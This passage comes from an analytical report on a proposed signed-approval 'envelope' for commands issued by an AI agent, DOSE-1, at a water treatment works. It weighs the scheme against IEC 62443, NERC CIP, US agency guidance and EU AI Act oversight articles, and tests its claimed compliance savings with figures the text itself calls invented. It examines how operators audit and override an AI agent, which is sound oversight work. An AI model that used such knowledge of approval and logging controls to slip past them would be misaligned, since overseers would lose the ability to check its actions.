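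IEC 62443 requires dual approval only at its highest security level. If DOSE-1 proposes a change and Okafor approves it, that might not count as dual approval, because only one human has considered the change. The standard advises against dual approval where a plant needs an immediate response, such as an emergency shutdown, which is consistent with the envelope's exemption for safety functions.

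The NERC CIP standards are mandatory for companies that run the main North American power grid, so they do not apply to a water works. They require a company to remove a departing employee's remote and physical access within 24 hours. This requirement covers the employee's own access, but it is less clear whether it covers a grant the employee signed for an agent.

Morrison and Whiteside write that both sets of standards already require plants to make consequential actions auditable. That overstates what NERC CIP requires. The minimum logging under CIP-007 covers successful and failed sign-ins and detected malicious code, but not each command to open a breaker. A power company may still have good reasons to keep a signed record of every such command.

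Official advice on AI comes closer to the envelope. In December 2025, CISA and its partners warned that regulations may require a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions, which may be hard to produce. The May 2026 guidance on agents recommends keeping human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. In October, the US National Security Agency urged owners of industrial systems in defence and national security to verify users, devices and communications continuously, even inside their own networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. Checking every command from an agent fits that approach, but a civilian waterworks has no duty to follow it.

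### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is law, but its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. If the works were in the EU, DOSE-1's status would be debatable. It probably wouldn't be a safety component if it saved chlorine within a band that other equipment enforces, but it might be if the works relied on it to keep the water disinfected.

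The most relevant articles are 12, 14 and 26. Articles 12 and 14 mainly bind the provider, here DOSE-1's supplier. Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Article 26 binds the works as the deployer. The works must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

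Sharif says a signed audit trail helps meet Articles 12 and 14. The envelope's record would help with Article 12, but it covers commands and may omit the tickets and readings that led to them. It helps less with Article 14, under which overseers should understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias and be able to override or stop it. Okafor's signature shows none of this, so the works would still need his training record and evidence that he had enough time to refuse.

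As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to high-risk AI in utilities from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A plant should check the current consolidated text before relying on the later date, because the duties already apply unless the amendment has taken effect.

### Would compliance savings pay for adoption?

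Control-system vendors, plant owners and the firms that run identity services and logs must all invest for the envelope to be adopted. Morrison and Whiteside expect this to happen without a mandate, because plants already pay to gather audit evidence, often by hand, and the envelope would make this cheaper. They give no figures, so the claim needs at least a rough test.

Suppose the works spends 200 hours a year on audit evidence. If 10 percent of that concerns who commanded the process, and DOSE-1 issues half the commands, the envelope could save at most 200 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 10 hours. Maintaining the grants, keys, approver directory and log might take an hour a week, or 52 hours a year. The works would then spend at least 42 more hours a year than before, not counting the gateway and the pilot.

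A large power company might save time overall. If it spent 20,000 hours a year on evidence, the same percentages would save 1,000 hours, and one team could perhaps maintain the envelopes for all its sites in 400 hours. Judging by these invented numbers, the claim seems more plausible for large companies with many agents than for a small plant with one.

Calling this an existing cost is also a problem, because the works had no agent commands to account for before it installed DOSE-1. The envelope may be cheaper than some other way of tracking DOSE-1, but that only reduces a cost the agent created. If Okafor typed in DOSE-1's suggestions instead, the ordinary login records might satisfy an auditor at no extra cost.

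The savings would also go to the plant's owner, while vendors would do much of the development work. A vendor will invest if customers pay more for equipment that supports the envelope, or if a regulator or insurer demands it. Neither seems likely until an auditor has accepted the records in place of older evidence. A pilot could provide the missing figures if the plant recorded the hours it spent on audit evidence for a year before and a year after introducing the envelope, and asked its auditor which older records it could stop producing.
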